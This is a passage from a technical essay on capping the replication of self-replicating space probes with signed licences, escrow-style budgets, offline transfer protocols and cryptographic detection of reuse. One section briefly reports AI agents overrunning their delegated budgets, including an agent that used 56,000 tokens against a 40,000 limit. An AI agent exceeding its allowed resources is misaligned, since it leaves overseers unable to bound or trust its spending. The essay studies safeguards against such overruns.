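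Allowing a choice of destination weakens security. A verifier that sends confirmations needs a private key, and a holder that stole the key could send confirmations to any number of stars. A verifier that only checks one-star licences from home does not need this key.

### Storing a licence for every star

An issuer that did not know which stars its probes would reach could sign a licence for each possible destination. At 200 bytes each, licences for 10¹¹ stars would take up 20 terabytes, which fits on one large disk drive today.

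Signatures that resist quantum computers make the licences much bigger. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares today's 64-byte signatures with the 2,420-byte signatures of ML-DSA-44, a newer scheme. If 64 of the original 200 bytes were the signature, switching to ML-DSA-44 would raise the total to 256 terabytes.

A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, lets one signature cover all the licences. The issuer computes the digest of each licence, combines the digests in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this until a single digest remains. This last digest is the root, and it is the only thing the issuer signs. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, give an example with seven entries. To prove that licence 4 is one of the seven, a holder supplies three digests, and the verifier does the following:

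1. It hashes licence 4.
2. It combines the result with the digest of licence 3 and hashes the pair.
3. It combines that result with the digest that covers licences 1 and 2, and hashes again.
4. It combines that result with the digest that covers licences 5 to 7, hashes once more, and compares the answer with the signed root.

Each extra digest in the proof doubles the number of licences the tree can hold. A tree for 100 billion licences needs 37 digests per proof, because 36 allow only about 69 billion licences and 37 allow about 137 billion. At 32 bytes per digest, the proof is 1,184 bytes long. Benjamin and colleagues likewise give 32 digests for 4.3 billion (about 2³²) entries.

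| Format | One licence with everything needed to check it | Licences for 10¹¹ stars |
|---|---|---|
| Separate licences with 64-byte signatures | 200 bytes | 20 terabytes |
| Separate licences with ML-DSA-44 signatures | 2,556 bytes | 256 terabytes |
| Hash tree with one ML-DSA-44 signature | 3,740 bytes | 13.6 terabytes |

The tree saves space when a probe carries the whole collection, because the probe can compute any proof from the licences. A single licence is larger with its proof, but it shrinks to 1,320 bytes if the verifier already has the signed root.

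Storage is a smaller problem than transmission. Bailer-Jones cites a design that would send 266 bits per second from Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, using a 100-watt laser and a 30-metre receiving telescope. At that rate, a 3,740-byte licence would take under two minutes to send, but the 13.6-terabyte collection would take about 13,000 years, so the collection has to travel on board.

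If every star has the same terms, even the tree is unnecessary. The issuer can sign one short rule, such as "two builds at each star in this catalogue", and the record at each star counts builds up to that limit. A tree is useful when the terms differ, for instance if the issuer allows ten builds at one star and none at another.

### A verifier that is wrong about its location

An honest probe should easily be able to tell which star it has reached. In 2020 NASA's New Horizons spacecraft, then 47 au from the Sun, photographed two nearby stars, which appeared in slightly different positions than they do from Earth. *A Demonstration of Interstellar Navigation Using New Horizons* (Lauer, Munro and colleagues, 2025) used these shifts to locate the spacecraft to within 0.44 au. Simulations in *Lost in space?* (2021) suggest that a probe light-years from the Sun could find its position to within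 3 au by measuring the angles between the 20 nearest stars. Proxima Centauri is 270,000 au from the Sun, so an error of 3 au could hardly lead a probe to mistake one system for another.

The catalogue needs to account for the stars' motion. Proxima Centauri is approaching the Sun at about 21 kilometres per second, and at that speed a star covers 0.7 light-years in 10,000 years. The issuer should also treat stars that orbit one another as a single system, or a probe could collect several stars' licences without leaving that system.

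Deliberate deception is more serious. A holder that controls the cameras can feed the verifier images of another star's sky. Sealing a telescope inside the verifier's trusted hardware would protect the images, but the holder could still put a display in front of the lens. If the probe carries all 10¹¹ licences, a verifier that can be fooled into registering any location could accept them one after another without moving. Deceived verifiers elsewhere could accept the same licences.

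As a safeguard, the verifier can store its last location and reject any new one that its probe could not have reached in the time since. If the probe's top speed is a tenth of the speed of light, the holder would need at least 42.5 years to fake a move of 4.25 light-years. This delays the fraud but does not prevent it, and it works only if the holder cannot speed up the verifier's clock or roll back its memory.

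### A star that loses its record

Suppose a probe arrives at B with licence 3 and finds no record there. Either no earlier probe reached B, or one arrived, spent the licence and sent its offspring away, and then the station holding the record failed. The probe may have no way to tell which happened. If probes refused to replicate whenever they found no record, the first probe at any star could never replicate.

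One remedy is to keep a second copy of the record at the parent star, A. Before releasing the machinery, the verifier at B would report to A that it was spending licence 3 and wait for an acknowledgement, which would take 20 years if the stars were 10 light-years apart. Later arrivals could then check A's copy. Alternatively, A could name one probe's verifier as B's record-keeper before launch, since that verifier already exists. Later arrivals would not build without its reply, so losing the record-keeper would waste the licence instead of allowing reuse.

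Occasional losses need not lead to runaway growth. Suppose that each star's licence allows k builds, that every nearby star has already spent its licence, and that a new arrival finds the record missing with probability q. Each surplus probe then produces qk more on average. If qk is less than 1, a single surplus probe leads to an average total, including itself, of

1 / (1 − qk)

With two builds per star and a 1 percent chance of a missing record, the average total is 1.02. With 1,000 builds per star, the average is finite only if fewer than one record in 1,000 is missing. A small allowance at each star therefore limits both the intended population and the damage from lost records.

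### Failed voyages and unsuitable stars

Some licences will never be used because no probe reaches the star they name. Bailer-Jones reports simulations in which about a centimetre of graphite or quartz protects a spacecraft from all but the largest dust impacts. A large enough grain could still destroy it, so Bailer-Jones suggests sending swarms of spacecraft.

A parent can guard against a probe failing by copying its licence to a second probe and sending both to B, where the record ensures that only one of them uses it. If each probe has a 10 percent chance of failure and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 1 percent. But the parent has to use another of its own builds to make the second probe.

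A probe may also reach its star and find too little metal to build anything. The issuer could move the licence to another star, but this can allow parallel use again. Suppose the issuer expects a report from B in year 110, hears nothing by year 150, and signs a replacement for licence 3 that is valid at C. If the probe at B is working but its transmitter has failed, the probes at B and C can both build under what was meant to be a single permission.

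To prevent this, B must confirm cancellation first:

1. The verifier at B marks licence 3 as spent without permitting any construction.
2. It signs a release and sends it to the issuer.
3. The issuer signs a licence for C only after receiving the release.

NetCents moves money between shops in a similar way. Its "floating scrip" is active at one vendor at a time, and the current vendor must sign the scrip and its balance before another vendor can receive it. If the issuer, B and C are all 10 light-years apart, sending the release and then the new licence takes 20 years in total, and a probe flying from B to C would arrive 80 years after the licence.

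Cancellation works when a star is unsuitable, because a verifier is there to sign the release, but not when a probe is lost. The issuer could instead give licence 3 an expiry date and make the replacement valid only from a later date, with a margin for slow clocks. This needs no reply, but it fails if the clock at B has stopped for long enough.

Accepting that some licences will go unused is simpler than replacing them. An issuer that wants about 1,000 new probes and expects a tenth of its licences to go unused can sign 1,111 single-build licences, each for a different star. If every voyage succeeds, there will be at most 111 more probes than it wanted.

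### Barlow's exploration patches

One-star licences work best when someone has decided which probes will go where. Barlow (2012) proposes such a plan in *Galactic exploration by directed self-replicating probes*. Probes would travel at a hundredth of the speed of light, in hops short enough that at least 90 percent arrive. Some systems they reached would become branch nodes, from which probes would explore an assigned patch of stars. The rest would be end nodes, where probes would explore only that system and send nothing further.

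In the later stages, each branch node would send out about ten full probes to start the next generation. It would send reduced probes, which can explore but cannot build copies, to the other stars in its patch. One of those stars would get a full probe only if the first report justified it. Barlow estimates that this would cut full replications by a factor of about 1,000, from roughly 4 × 10¹¹ to about 400 million. At 200 bytes each, the licences for these would take up 80 gigabytes.

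A branch node's licence could name its star, permit ten builds and list the ten targets. If each target appears in only one licence, probes from different parents would not normally be sent to the same star, so a missing record there rarely matters. Reduced probes, which need no replication licences, can identify unsuitable stars before the issuer signs licences for them.

Barlow's colonies would divide up the stars by consulting their neighbours, which are 10 to 100 light-years away. A question and answer over 100 light-years takes 200 years, but a probe takes 10,000 years to fly that far, so the colonies have time to agree before launch. Turning their agreement into licences is harder, because the colonies must again either wait a long time for the distant issuer or each have a new issuer. An issuer could avoid both problems by assigning the patches before the first launch, if it had a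 good enough catalogue.

Barlow also wants colonies to send more probes to regions left unexplored because earlier probes failed. A second probe to the same star can carry a copy of the original licence, but a probe sent to a different star would need a new licence and confirmation that the old one had been cancelled.

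## Dividing a fixed replication budget among offspring

One-star licences specify where each probe may be built. An issuer that wants to limit only the total number of probes could instead give the first probe a budget, such as 1,000 builds, to divide among its descendants. Each descendant would then build from its own share, at any star, without consulting the others.

The shares have to be exclusive, so a parent that gives an offspring 499 builds deducts them from its own allowance. Neither then needs to know how many builds the other has made. If every probe instead had permission for "up to 1,000 builds in total", each would have to track the others' builds, which would require a shared ledger.

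### Escrow and the bounded counter

Databases have used this method, called escrow, since the 1980s. A typical case is an online shop that keeps copies of its stock records on several continents. No sale should take the stock below zero, but checking with every data centre before each sale is slow. *Extending Eventually Consistent Cloud Databases for Enforcing Numeric Invariants* (Balegas, Serra and colleagues, 2015) describes a version of escrow, called a bounded counter, that needs no central coordinator.

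In their example, a counter stands at 40 and must not fall below 10. The difference gives 30 rights, each of which permits subtracting one. If three data centres hold 10 rights each, none can subtract more than 10, so the counter stays at 10 or above even if the three never communicate. A centre that runs out of rights must refuse further subtractions or get more rights from another centre.

A centre calculates its remaining rights by adding those it has created or received and subtracting those it has used or given away. Suppose the first centre starts with all 30, gives 10 to each of the others and uses 5, leaving it with 5. The second creates a right by adding one to the counter and uses 4, so it has 7. The third uses 2 and has 8. The counter now stands at 30, and the remaining 20 rights are exactly enough to bring it down to 10.

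A centre never overestimates the rights it holds, even when its information is out of date. Only the centre itself can use or give away its rights, so it knows about every reduction. Any news still on its way can only concern rights that another centre has sent it, which would add to its total. For a probe, a message that arrives centuries late could therefore delay construction but could not cause an extra build.

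Balegas and colleagues tested the method with a counter that started at 6,000 and clients at three data centres. An ordinary replicated counter let the clients subtract too much, and the excess grew with the number of clients. The bounded counter never went past its limit.

### Dividing rights between parent and offspring

For probes, one right permits one build. A verifier with b rights would follow these steps:

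1. It deducts one right and releases the machinery for one build.
2. The offspring's new verifier generates a key pair and gives the parent's verifier its public key.
3. The parent's verifier chooses a number g between 0 and b − 1, deducts g rights, and signs a message granting them to that key.
4. The parent keeps the remaining b − 1 − g rights.

The new verifier accepts the grant only if a chain of signatures connects the grant to the issuer. The parent names the new verifier in the grant after building it, so nobody has to know the verifier's identity in advance or wait for a distant issuer.

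To prove that the total never exceeds the initial budget B, let N be the number of builds so far and S the number of rights that all verifiers hold between them. At the start, N = 0 and S = B, so N + S = B. Building an offspring and giving it rights replaces the parent's b rights with one build and two smaller holdings:

1 + g + (b − 1 − g) = b

This leaves N + S unchanged. If a probe is destroyed, S falls and N stays the same. No step increases N + S, so N + S ≤ B at all times. Since S cannot be negative, N ≤ B.

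The proof does not depend on distance, time or the order of events, so it covers spacelike separated builds. The dilemma at B and C does not arise because no two verifiers are ever entitled to use the same right.

Suppose the first probe has 1,000 rights, and each probe builds two offspring and divides its remaining rights between them as evenly as it can. The first probe spends one right to build its first offspring, gives it 499 and keeps 500. It then spends another to build its second offspring and gives it the remaining 499.

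| Generation | New probes | Total so far | Rights left in all | Most rights held by one new probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 998 | 499 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 994 | 249 |
| 3 | 8 | 14 | 986 | 124 |
| 4 | 16 | 30 | 970 | 61 |
| 5 | 32 | 62 | 938 | 30 |
| 6 | 64 | 126 | 874 | 14 |
| 7 | 128 | 254 | 746 | 6 |
| 8 | 256 | 510 | 490 | 2 |
| 9 | 490 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

Other divisions change the shape of the tree but not the limit. If every parent gives all its remaining rights to a single offspring, the probes form a line of 1,000 generations. If the first probe keeps all its rights, it builds all 1,000 probes itself.

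The stock of identity modules followed nearly the same arithmetic, but rights are numbers, so they add no weight. A budget of 282 billion fits in 39 bits. A parent can also send rights by radio to an offspring that has already left.

### Ellery's limit on generations

Ellery's generation counter, mentioned earlier, works differently. Ellery (2022), in *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, borrows the idea from telomeres, the caps at the ends of chromosomes, which get shorter each time a cell divides. Human cells typically stop dividing after about 50 divisions. Ellery's machine would store its instructions in magnetic cores, tiny rings that hold one bit each, with a tail of blank cores attached. It would replicate in four steps:

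1. The machine physically removes one core from its own tail.
2. A second counter sets how many offspring it will build in this generation, normally two.
3. The machine assembles a blank memory for the offspring, with a tail as short as its own.
4. It copies its instructions into the new memory.

A machine with no tail left cannot replicate. Ellery prefers removing a core to lowering a stored number because a physical change is more robust.

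The population triples in each generation, because every parent builds two offspring and can build again in the next. After 13 generations, there are 3¹³ = 1,594,323 probes, which Ellery gives as 1.5 million. After 24, there are 282 billion, as found earlier. Ellery's figure of 424 billion is higher because it counts surviving probes again in each generation. Counting 13 generations that way would give 2.4 million.

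Ellery warns that the second counter is a weak point. A machine that builds one offspring per generation needs only the tail, but building two requires an extra mechanism, such as a toggle switch. If that fails, the machine might keep building offspring without shortening its tail. Ellery compares this to cancer, in which cells often reactivate an enzyme that rebuilds their telomeres. If the fault passed to every offspring and each machine built ten per generation, 13 generations would produce 34.5 trillion machines.

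As a last safeguard, Ellery suggests a stored computer virus that activates when a machine starts a third offspring in one generation. The virus would change the machine's neural networks so that they output only their own settings.

Every build uses one right, so a probe that builds ten offspring instead of two runs out sooner, and the budget does not need a second counter. Errors in the stored number are a bigger worry, since flipping a single bit can turn 5 rights into 1,029. A verifier could guard against this by keeping several copies of the number and using the lowest.

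### Moving rights without duplicating them

A transfer of rights deducts them on one machine and adds them on another, and the exchange may stop between the two steps. In *Intrinsic Value Modules* (November 2026), Fathi and Rahimi propose a protocol for this problem in offline money. Each user has a tamper-resistant module that stores a balance and a signing key, and two modules can complete a payment without contacting anyone else.

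Suppose a parent has 999 rights after building its first offspring and wants to transfer 499 of them. The protocol would work as follows:

1. **Reserve.** The offspring's module creates a new session number, records it permanently, and sends it to the parent with its public key and the amount.
2. **Debit.** The parent's module checks the request and its own balance. In a single step, it subtracts 499 and records the transfer as pending. It then signs a certificate that is valid only for that public key, amount and session number.
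3. **Credit.** The offspring's module checks the certificate. In a single step, it marks the session number as used and adds 499 to its balance. It then returns a signed receipt.
4. **Receipt.** The parent's module checks the receipt and deletes the pending record.

Each module saves its new state in permanent memory before sending the message that depends on it. The table shows what happens if the exchange stops partway.

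| Where the exchange stops | Parent's rights | Offspring's rights | Usable total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the debit | 999 | 0 | 999 |
| After the debit, before the credit | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| After the credit, before the receipt arrives | 500 | 499 | 999 |

In the middle case, 499 rights are pending. The parent can resend the same certificate once contact resumes, and the offspring will add the rights only once because it marks the session number as used. If the offspring's module is destroyed before it adds them, the 499 rights stay locked forever. An interruption can therefore destroy rights but cannot duplicate them. If the credit came before the debit, an interruption between the two would leave 999 rights with the parent and 499 with the offspring, for a total of 1,498.

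The protocol needs no clock, ledger or long-distance network, and it tolerates messages that someone delays, drops or repeats. But it depends heavily on the hardware:

- Nobody can extract a module's signing key.
- Nobody, including the owner, can copy, alter or roll back the module's stored state.
- The module runs only its approved program, and each update to its memory happens either completely or not at all.
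- A trusted manufacturer certifies each module's key and program so that other modules can recognise it as genuine.
- The manufacturer and the issuer keep their own signing keys secret.

Fathi and Rahimi present this as a specification for future hardware and do not claim that existing devices meet it. Certification is especially awkward for probes, because the parent manufactures the offspring's module. The parent's verifier must confirm that it is communicating with a real module and not a program imitating one, since an imitation could use rights without deducting them.

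### Budgets for AI agents that delegate

AI agents already divide budgets in this way. A user might allow an agent to make 100 paid requests to online services, and the agent might pass parts of the job to other agents, which delegate in turn. *Token Budgets* (2026) lists 63 incidents in which agents overran their budgets. It also describes a budget written in the programming language Rust, whose compiler rejects any program that copies the budget or uses it after giving it away.

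*Agent Contracts* (2026) requires that the budgets an agent gives to others add up to no more than its own. A team of three agents followed this rule in all 50 trials. In one trial, though, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens (the pieces of text that language models process) used 56,000 before the system stopped it. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) points out that the system checks spending only between actions, so a single action can exceed the limit. A verifier avoids this by deducting a replication right before construction starts.

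Zhu and Wang's own work, from October 2026, deals with lost messages, crashes and broken connections. They treat a budget as a set of individually numbered rights, each of which has one owner at a time, and prove that

available + in transit + reserved + quarantined + used + forfeited = issued

Reserved rights are set aside for an action that has not yet started. Quarantined rights belong to actions whose outcome is unknown, for example because a reply never came. Forfeited rights are those the system has permanently given up.

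They also prove that two agents that lose contact while sharing one unassigned unit cannot both be free to spend it without risking an overrun. Their remedy, exclusive preallocation, assigns each unit to one agent before contact is lost. Each group of agents can then keep spending its own units during the break, but a group that runs out has to wait, even if another has plenty.

Numbering the rights keeps agents from counting the same right twice when they combine their budgets, because the system merges two sets only if they have no rights in common. Probes that met at one star could apply the same rule, and if a right appeared in both sets, the probes would know that someone had copied it.

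Zhu and Wang tested a small version of the system by crashing it at chosen moments and using software to explore many possible sequences of events. The system never exceeded its budget in the cases they tried. With the same tests, they also detected the fault in a deliberately flawed version that refunded rights after a timeout.

### Lost probes and unlucky guesses

Exclusive shares waste rights when probes fail. If one of the first two offspring in the 1,000-right tree is lost in flight, its 499 rights are lost too, and nearly half the intended population is never built. If each offspring has a 10 percent chance of failing before it builds anything, the expected number of builds falls from 1,000 to about 484, because each failure also eliminates the descendants that probe would have had.

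Parents can reduce the waste by keeping the rights until their offspring arrive. A probe lost in flight then wastes only the one right that its parent used to build it. With stars 10 light-years apart, an offspring that requests its share on arrival waits 20 years for the reply, so each 100-year hop takes 120 years. An offspring could also carry a few rights, so that it can start building at once while it requests the rest by radio. Both arrangements fail if the parent or its transmitter breaks down during the flight.

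A parent also has to guess how many rights each offspring will need. One offspring may run out of rights in a system full of accessible metal, while another has 499 rights and nothing to build with. Balegas and colleagues consider such needs impossible to predict, so their data centres keep transferring rights to one another. A centre that is running low requests half the difference between its own rights and those of a better-supplied centre. The better-supplied centre never gives away more than half of its rights.

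Under that rule, a probe with 3 rights could request 100 from a probe with 203, leaving each with 103. To prevent duplicate transfers, the first probe includes in its request the total number of rights it has received from the second. If the second has already sent more than that, it ignores the request. In the data centre trial, most subtractions were fast, but some were delayed while a centre fetched more rights. These delays became more common as the supply ran down. Between stars 10 light-years apart, each delay would last 20 years.

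Research on patchy radio networks offers some guidance on the first division. *Efficient Routing in Intermittently Connected Mobile Networks* (Spyropoulos, Psounis and Raghavendra, 2008) studies networks that usually have no complete route from sender to recipient, such as those formed by sensors that track wild animals. One solution is to spread a fixed number of copies of a message among the devices the sender meets. *Efficient Routing for Safety Applications in Vehicular Networks* shows that it is best for each vehicle to give away half its remaining copies at a time, provided that all vehicles move independently and according to the same pattern. If they don't, the best division may be uneven.

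An even division also makes sense for probes if the parent has no information that distinguishes the destinations. If its telescopes show far more asteroids around one star, it should send more rights to that star.

### Why nobody can safely recover lost rights

A parent might try to reclaim the rights of an offspring that has stopped transmitting. Zhu and Wang show how this goes wrong with two AI agents that have one unit each:

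1. The second agent spends its unit.
2. The first agent sends a payment request, but the reply gets lost.
3. After a timeout, the controller assumes that the first agent has failed and refunds its unit.
4. The second agent spends the refunded unit.
5. The first agent's original payment goes through, which makes three payments on a budget of two.

A longer timeout does not help, because the controller cannot distinguish a failed request from one whose reply is late. Similarly, a silent probe may still be working if only its transmitter has failed. If the first probe in the 1,000-right tree reclaimed the rights of both its offspring and both were still working, the total could reach 1,998.

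Designers of offline digital cash have run into the same conflict. Guiraud, Tundis and Winstel (2026), in *Perspectives on Objectives and Design Principles in Offline Payments*, examine central bank money that people could exchange between phones or cards without a network. They conclude that if such a system completely prevents double spending, it cannot restore the money from a lost device. The owner cannot prove that the device is gone and not just hidden, and the bank cannot block a device that never goes online. They also cite a trilemma from earlier work, which says that a system can have at most two of these properties:

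- People can pay offline.
- Nobody can double spend.
- Losing a device does not mean losing the money on it.

An issuer that wants a strict limit and construction without long waits must therefore accept that lost rights cannot be recovered. Balegas and colleagues allow recovery when a data centre fails permanently, because the other centres have records of the rights it held. But an operator on Earth can check whether a data centre still exists, whereas a parent 10 light-years from its offspring cannot check whether they do.

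A parent can safely recover unused replication rights from an offspring that still works. The offspring's verifier can deduct the rights and send them back using the same protocol, which would be useful if the offspring had found nothing to build with.

### Copying a probe copies its budget

The proof that N can never exceed B assumes that rights move from one verifier to another and are never copied. Copying a probe's full state breaks this assumption and adds rights to the total. If someone copies the memory and keys of a probe with 499 rights into a second machine, both have 499 rights and the same identity. Together they can build 998 probes, even though both verifiers deduct one right per build and follow every other rule.

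A rollback has the same effect on a single machine. A probe could give away 499 of its 999 rights, restore its earlier memory, and have 999 again.

None of the protections described so far prevents this. The Rust compiler can reject a program that copies its own budget, but it cannot stop someone from copying the computer's entire memory while the program is running. Balegas and colleagues assume that data centres recover from crashes with their stored records intact, and restoring a backup breaks that assumption. Fathi and Rahimi state that their guarantees fail if anyone copies or rolls back a module's state.

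Requiring several verifiers to approve each build would protect against a single dishonest one. Sridhar, Sonnino and Kokoris-Kogias (2025) note in *Stingray* that when a system simply divides a budget among machines, one malicious machine can approve unlimited spending. Their payment system requires signatures from more than two-thirds of the machines. Suppose four verifiers at one star control a budget of 30 builds, each build needs three signatures, and one verifier may be dishonest. If every honest verifier signs at most 20 times, the three honest ones produce at most 60 signatures. Each build needs at least two signatures from honest verifiers, so the group can approve at most 30 builds.

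With this protection, if all four verifiers are honest and sign every build, they reach their limits after 20 builds and have to compare records before approving more. In large groups, the share of the budget available before such a check falls to about half. The protection also doesn't prevent reuse through a full copy of the system, because a holder that copied all four verifiers would have a second group able to approve another 30 builds.

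A budget is therefore only as secure as the hardware that stores it. If a verifier's key comes from a physical unclonable function and its rights are in a counter on the same chip, a copy of the memory is useless in another machine. The parent then has to transfer rights deliberately, and routine backups don't duplicate them.

Without such hardware, routine backups make the budget useless as a limit. If each parent copies its full state, including its remaining rights, into every offspring instead of dividing the rights, a budget of b rights allows 2ᵇ − 1 builds, just as b single-build licences did. The budget is then equivalent to one of Ellery's tails with b cores and one offspring per generation. For 1,000 rights, the limit is about 10³⁰¹ probes, far more than the number of atoms in the observable Universe.

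## One-time signatures and the detection of reuse

A copied budget works in two machines because both have the same signing key. In a one-time signature scheme, a key is safe only if it signs a single message. Such a scheme does not prevent double spending, because a licence can still be copied. Related schemes can ensure that a holder that uses a licence twice leaves proof of it, but the proof may take a long time to reach anyone who can act on it.

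### Lamport's scheme

The computer scientist Leslie Lamport invented the first digital signature scheme around 1975, after Whitfield Diffie described the problem to him in a Berkeley coffee house. Lamport recalls in *Constructing Digital Signatures from a One Way Function* (2010) that it was not very practical, since signing a single bit took perhaps 64 bits of published key. A version for 256-bit digests works like this:

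1. **Keys.** The signer generates 256 pairs of random secret values. In each pair, one value stands for 0 and the other for 1. The signer hashes all 512 values and publishes the results as its public key.
2. **Signing.** The signer computes the message's digest and reveals one value from each pair. If the digest begins 101, it reveals the value for 1 from the first pair, the value for 0 from the second and the value for 1 from the third.
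3. **Verifying.** The verifier computes the digest, hashes the 256 revealed values and compares the results with the matching parts of the public key.

If each value is 32 bytes long, the public key takes up 16 kilobytes and a signature takes up 8. The pairs resemble those in a one-time memory, but a one-time memory destroys the string the user does not choose. A signer using Lamport's scheme still has the 256 unrevealed values and can sign again.

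A second signature weakens the key. Two random digests differ at about half of their 256 positions, and both secret values at those positions are now public. At the other 128 or so, a forger has only one value, so it needs a message whose digest has the matching bit at each of them. A third signature reduces these positions to about 64, because three random digests all agree at about a quarter of their positions.

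| Signatures made with one key | Positions that still constrain a forger | Messages a forger must try, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷ |
| 2 | About 128 | 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸ |
| 3 | About 64 | 2⁶⁴, or about 2 × 10¹⁹ |
| 4 | About 32 | 2³², or about 4 billion |

At 10²¹ hashes per second, roughly the speed of the whole Bitcoin network, a forger would need about 11 billion years after two signatures but about 0.02 seconds after three. An attacker who can choose the second message needs less work than the table shows, because it can look for a digest that differs from the first at more than half of the positions.

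Modern schemes are more compact, but reusing a key is more dangerous. They hash a secret value many times to form a chain, and the signer reveals one point on the chain to sign several bits at once. Anyone can compute the later points from an earlier one, so a forger with two signatures can start from the earlier of the two points revealed on each chain. *Recommendation for Stateful Hash-Based Signature Schemes* (Cooper, Apon and colleagues, 2020), a US government standard, warns that signing two different messages with one key is enough to make forgery feasible.

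### A rule for the signer

The term "one-time" restricts only the signer's use of the key. The textbook *Cryptography* notes that anyone can verify a one-time signature any number of times.

Suppose the issuer signs licence 3 with a new Lamport key and then destroys the private key. The signature consists of 256 revealed values, which the probe at A copies to B and C along with the rest of its memory. The verifiers at B and C hash these values, find that the hashes match the public key, and each permit a build. The signature scheme has worked as designed, since the issuer has signed only once and nobody has learned any other secret value. A quantum key that destroyed itself by signing would not prevent this if the issuer held it, because the probe copies the finished signature, not the key.

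Reusing a licence would require a second signature only if the holder had to sign something new for each build. The holder would then need its own signing key, which a routine backup can also copy.

### How a backup reuses a key

Operators of one-time keys already have to deal with backups. To sign many messages, a signer generates many one-time keys and combines them in a hash tree, whose root serves as the public key for all of them. A counter, called the state, records which keys the signer has used. *Hash-Based Signatures* (Wiggers, Bashiri and colleagues, September 2026), which is IETF guidance, requires that no two signing operations start from the same state.

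Restoring a backup can easily break this rule by rolling back the counter, even without an attacker. Suppose an issuer backs up its signing computer when the counter is at 100, signs 50 more licences with keys 100 to 149, and then loses the computer. Restoring the backup returns the counter to 100, so the next licence reuses key 100 on a different message. Wiggers and colleagues also warn about copying a virtual machine, a complete computer simulated in software, because both copies continue from the same counter. A parent probe that copies its memory into its offspring creates much the same problem.

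A power cut can also restore an old counter value, because an operating system may hold the new one in temporary memory before writing it to permanent storage. Cooper and colleagues therefore require the device to store the new value permanently before releasing the signature, just as a verifier should mark a licence as spent before permitting a build. Their standard also forbids exporting private keys, even in encrypted form.

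That ban prevents cloning, but it also rules out ordinary backups, the same conflict that Guiraud and colleagues found in offline money. Wiggers and colleagues describe several partial solutions:

- **Separate sectors.** The signer divides a tree of 1,024 keys into, say, four sectors of 256, each generated from its own random seed on a separate device. Losing a device wastes its sector, just as losing a probe wastes its share of a budget.
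- **Keys assigned in advance.** Key 3 may sign only licence 3. A restored signer can then safely skip any licence it may already have signed, but it must never sign a second version of one.
- **Time windows.** The first 128 keys work only in the first period, the next 128 only in the second, and so on. After a failure, the replacement waits for the next period before it signs anything. Its clock must never run backwards, and two copies running at once would still reuse keys.

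A verifier normally has to trust the signer to use each one-time key only once. But Wiggers and colleagues point out that each signature contains the number of its one-time key, so anyone with access to all the signatures could easily spot a number that appears twice. A collection of signatures from different star systems would always be out of date, but it could still reveal reuse eventually.

### Countersigning each build

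To make reuse visible, the issuer can require the holder to countersign each build and name the child. Every licence would include a public key, and the matching private key would travel with the licence. A build would then go as follows:

1. The local verifier allows the probe to make one new verifier chip, whose physical unclonable function supplies a public key.
2. The holder signs a statement such as "licence 3, used at star B for the child with this key".
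3. The local verifier checks the issuer's signature on the licence and the holder's signature on the statement, then releases the rest of the machinery.
4. The child carries both signatures as a birth certificate, and the local station broadcasts a copy.

If the probes at B and C both use licence 3, they produce two statements that name different children. Anyone who obtains both statements, whether by radio or from the children themselves, has proof of double use. Nobody without the licence's private key can fabricate this proof, so a malicious station cannot falsely accuse a probe at another star.

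The child's name has to come from its hardware. If the name were only a key generated in software, the probes at B and C could agree to give both children the same key, and a careless copy might do so by accident. Naming the star as well would reveal a conflict between B and C, but not one between two builds at B.

Countersigning does not show which probe misbehaved. The probes at A, B and C all inherited the private key for licence 3, and a signature made with it looks the same whichever of them signed.

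### How two answers reveal a secret

A conflict can also expose a secret that a single use keeps hidden. The principle needs only a little arithmetic modulo 101, in which every result is the remainder after division by 101. The holder has a secret number s that is the same for all its licences, and each licence adds another secret number k. When the holder presents a licence, the verifier sends a challenge c and the holder must reply with

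r = k + cs mod 101

Suppose s = 37, and k = 20 for licence 3.

- The verifier at B sends the challenge 5. The reply is 20 + 5 × 37 = 205, which leaves 3.
- The verifier at C sends the challenge 9. The reply is 20 + 9 × 37 = 353, which leaves 50.

Either reply alone says nothing about s, because every possible s fits some k. The reply 3 to the challenge 5 could equally come from s = 0 and k = 3, or from s = 1 and k = 99. With both replies, an observer can subtract one from the other and eliminate k:

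50 − 3 = (9 − 5)s mod 101, so 4s = 47 mod 101

The only solution is s = 37, since 4 × 37 = 148 = 101 + 47. Real schemes use numbers hundreds of bits long. The licence also includes disguised forms of k and s that let the verifier check the reply without learning either number.

The challenge can be the digest of the statement that names the child, which lets the reply serve as the countersignature. Two different children then give different challenges, so using the licence for both reveals s. Similar arithmetic underlies ECDSA, a common signature scheme whose signer must never use the same secret nonce for two messages. Wiggers and colleagues compare that rule to the rule against reusing one-time keys.

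### Cash that identifies a double spender

Chaum, Fiat and Naor used this kind of exposure in *Untraceable Electronic Cash* (1990, first presented in 1988) to let shops accept digital coins without calling the bank. An honest customer stays anonymous, but a customer who spends a coin twice reveals her account number.

Each coin hides the account number in many pairs of strings. One string in each pair is random, and the other has a 1 wherever the random string differs from the account number and a 0 wherever they match. If the account number is 1011 and the random string is 0110, the second string is 1101. Either string alone looks random, but comparing the two in the same way gives the account number, 1011.

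1. **Withdrawal.** Alice prepares a number of these pairs in disguised form. The bank chooses half at random and makes her open them. If they all contain her account number, the bank signs the other half without seeing inside.
2. **Payment.** The shop sends one random bit for each remaining pair, and Alice reveals one string or the other accordingly.
3. **Deposit.** The shop sends the coin and Alice's replies to the bank, which keeps them.

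If Alice spends the coin at a second shop, that shop's random bits will almost certainly differ from the first shop's somewhere. The bank then has both strings from at least one pair and can work out her account number. With 20 pairs, the chance that two shops send identical bits is about one in a million.

A dishonest shopkeeper could help Alice reuse a coin. If she spends it at Bob's shop and passes the record to Charlie, both shopkeepers can deposit identical replies. The bank knows that one of them is lying, but it cannot tell which or trace the coin to Alice. Chaum and colleagues prevent this by giving each shop a fixed string of bits that differs from every other shop's in many places. For licences, each verifier could derive such a string from its hardware identity. This would also prevent verifiers at B and C from sending the same challenge if they inherited the same random number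 generator.

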